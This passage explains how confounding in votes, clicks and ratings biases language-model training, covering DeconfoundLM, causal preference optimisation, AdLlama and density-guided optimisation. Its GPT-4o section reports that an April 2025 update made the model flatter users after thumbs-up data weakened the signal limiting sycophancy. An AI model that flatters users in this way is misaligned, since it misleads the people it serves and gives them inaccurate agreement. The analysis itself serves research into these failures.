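The test was a simulation based on sports news. Each headline's score was its sentiment s (how positive it sounds) plus 0.1 times the popularity of the story, plus noise. Popularity depended on the team named in the headline, with 1 point for a West Coast team, 2 for a Central team and 3 for an East Coast team. In a harder, "entangled" version, popularity also fell by 10.5 for each unit of sentiment, as if bad news drew bigger crowds. Writing t for the team's points, the score in that version is

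$$s + 0.1(t - 10.5s) + \text{noise} = -0.05s + 0.1t + \text{noise}$$

A positive headline raises the score when popularity is held constant, but positive headlines in the data score very slightly lower. Training a model on these scores therefore doesn't reward it for writing positive headlines.

The table shows the average sentiment of 3,000 new headlines after training. Plain fine-tuning alone gave 0.48.

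| What the reward model learned from | Popularity unrelated to sentiment | Popularity entangled with sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| True sentiment plus noise | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Uncorrected score | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Uncorrected score, with popularity in the text input | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Uncorrected score, with popularity as a number | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeconfoundLM | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The models trained on uncorrected scores also named East Coast teams in well over 1,100 of the 3,000 headlines, compared with 613 after plain fine-tuning and about 500 with DeconfoundLM.

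An ordinary regression of score on popularity would have understated the effect in the entangled case, because the popular stories had gloomier headlines. The team's region could serve as an instrument to avoid this bias, since in the simulation it affects the score only through popularity.

Giving the reward model the popularity figure helped surprisingly little in the entangled case. The score depends only on sentiment, popularity and noise, so a model given both the headline and the popularity figure has enough information to separate the effects of sentiment and popularity. The failure probably comes from how these small models were trained (a single pass over 10,000 headlines) and may not occur with larger ones.

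DeconfoundLM can remove only recorded confounders, so it can't remove exposure from public forum data, which doesn't record it. It also assumes that the confounder adds a fixed amount to the outcome, whereas exposure multiplies votes. Going from 200 viewers to 1,000 adds 80 upvotes to an answer that 10% of viewers upvote, but only 40 to an answer that 5% upvote. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, though this fails for the many answers with no votes.

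Subtraction can also remove real quality. Loghmani points out that Upworthy's click-through rates may have changed from month to month partly because the editorial staff changed. If better editors wrote better headlines, correcting for the month would remove part of what the model should learn. Because of this uncertainty, Loghmani tested DeconfoundLM only in simulations, where the true effect is known, not on the Stack Exchange or Upworthy data.

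### Starting from a small experiment

Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency (2024), in *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem*, start from data in which chance decided who read what. They count crowdsourced ratings as a randomised experiment, because the platform assigns texts to annotators at random. Their method, causal preference optimisation (CPO), estimates the average rating that people would give to the language model's own writing. Let Y be a rating of text X, let P_R(X) be the chance that the experiment showed that text, and let P_f(X) be the chance that the language model f would write it. The value of the model is

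$$V(f) = E\left[\frac{P_f(X)}{P_R(X)} \, Y\right]$$

with the average taken over the experiment. Suppose an experiment shows texts A and B equally often, and their average ratings are 8 and 4. A language model that writes A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time gives them weights of 1.5 and 0.5. Its value is 0.5 × 1.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 = 7, the average rating its readers would give. Training raises this value by making A more likely, without a reward model or any paired comparisons. Every text that the language model might write needs some chance of appearing in the experiment, which is another version of positivity.

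Experiments are usually small, so Lin and colleagues add a model g that predicts ratings. A developer can train g on much larger logs, even confounded ones. The doubly robust version, DR-CPO, is

$$V(f) = E_{\text{experiment}}\left[\frac{P_f(X)}{P_R(X)} \, (Y - g(X))\right] + E_{\text{model's texts}}[g(X)]$$

If confounded logs lead g to predict 5 for A and 6 for B, the predictions alone give a value of 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 6 = 5.25. The experiment adds a correction of 0.5 × 1.5 × (8 − 5) + 0.5 × 0.5 × (4 − 6) = 1.75, which brings the total back to 7. Like other doubly robust estimates, this one is correct if either the probabilities or the predictions are right, and good predictions make it less noisy.

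The team tried both methods on Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, and compared them with plain fine-tuning and with a method that used only predicted ratings, which is close to ordinary RLHF. GPT-4 chose between the outputs. DR-CPO beat both alternatives at producing less hateful text when trained on comments from Reddit and another social network, which annotators had checked for hate speech. Plain CPO did best on texts about the Hong Kong democracy protests, which readers had rated by how strongly they thought the United States should support Hong Kong. Those ratings were hard to predict, so g may have added more noise than information.

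To imitate severe confounding, Lin and colleagues trained g on the Hong Kong ratings with their signs reversed, so that a 60 became −60. The method that relied on predictions alone got significantly worse. DR-CPO improved, which the team leaves for future work to explain. Perhaps the predictions had little influence on its training. Reversing every rating is also an odd way to imitate confounding, which on a real platform would raise some scores and lower others.

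Two details weaken the results. The proof that DR-CPO corrects bad predictions requires the experiment's true probabilities, but the team used a language model's estimates because they worked better in practice. GPT-4 was also a noisy judge. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, its agreement with human annotators was 0.22, and the annotators' agreement with each other was only 0.17.

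DR-CPO suits platform data because a developer could learn g from millions of votes and correct it with a few thousand randomly assigned ratings. But the correction pulls the language model towards the tastes of whoever supplied those ratings. If the raters are paid strangers and the voters are engineers, DR-CPO will treat the engineers' tastes as an error to remove.

### Training on real advertising clicks

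Jiang and colleagues trained a language model on Facebook ad clicks, using matched pairs of texts instead of a statistical correction. Advertisers on Facebook can submit several texts for one advertisement. The team paired texts that shared the same image, title and targeting, and marked the one with the higher click-through rate as preferred, which gave about 7 million pairs. Click-through rates already adjust for how often each text was shown, and each text needed at least 2,000 views.

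Some bias probably remains. Facebook's software tests the versions and shows the most engaging ones more often, so it doesn't divide viewers among them at random. If it shows different versions to different kinds of people, part of the gap in click-through rates comes from differences between their audiences.

The reward model predicted the winner in only 57% of new pairs, and random noise may explain much of the low accuracy. If 3.0% of viewers would click on one text and 3.3% on another, the weaker text would still be ahead nearly 30% of the time after 2,000 views each.

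Even so, the labels were useful. For ten weeks in 2024, 34,849 advertisers were randomly assigned to get suggestions from either this model, called AdLlama, or one trained only to imitate selected advertisements. The click-through rate was about 3.3% with AdLlama and 3.1% with the other model, a relative gain of 6.7% (p = 0.03). Because no group used a model trained on corrected labels, the experiment can't show how much the remaining bias hurt performance. Too much training made the text irrelevant or repetitive, so the team used a second reward model and some human judgements to decide when to stop.

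### Thumbs-up data and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT, and added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to several other reward signals. In its longer account of why the update flattered users, OpenAI says the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a weight of 0.2, the honest reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.78. At a weight of 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 1.05 to 1.00. Only the weight has changed, and each signal may accurately measure what it is meant to measure.

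The thumbs data were one of several possible causes. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI has not published a comparison with a version without the thumbs signal, so the signal's contribution is unknown.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. The A/B test may have correctly shown that users liked the update, but it relied on measures such as thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, which were likely to favour the same agreeable replies that the new reward signal had encouraged.

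OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This aim is sensible, but labels for long-term satisfaction are harder to extract. A user who leaves after a month has read hundreds of replies, and the logs don't show which ones drove them away. Han and colleagues also warn that long-term signals, such as whether users keep coming back, can be much harder to model than Love reactions.

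### Tests from 2026

As of early December 2026, no one appears to have published a test of a current language model trained on real vote logs corrected for exposure or herding. Wang and colleagues trained recent models with their ImplicitRM labels, but they simulated the copying behind those labels.

*Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) comes closer to real platform data. It trains language models on replies that an online community has accepted, meaning replies that survived moderation, drew engagement or became part of lasting discussions. The method represents each reply as a point in space, with similar replies close together. It finds past discussions that resemble the current one and favours new replies that fall where accepted replies are densest. In settings that included support forums for people with eating disorders, human annotators and subject experts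 preferred the resulting models to ones trained by plain fine-tuning or guided by prompts.

The density formula doesn't account for how many people saw each reply. If early replies get more engagement because of their position, they will fill the dense regions, and the model will learn to write like early commenters. Gerard and Volkova first checked the method against vote pairs from the Stanford dataset, which can't reveal this problem because position affects those votes too. They caution that a community's acceptance of a reply is not the same as endorsement.

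A direct test would be to train two copies of a current model, one on raw vote labels and the other on corrected labels from the same threads, then ask forum members to choose between their replies, shown in random order. About 10,000 choices would give a margin of error of one percentage point, enough to detect a small benefit from the correction.
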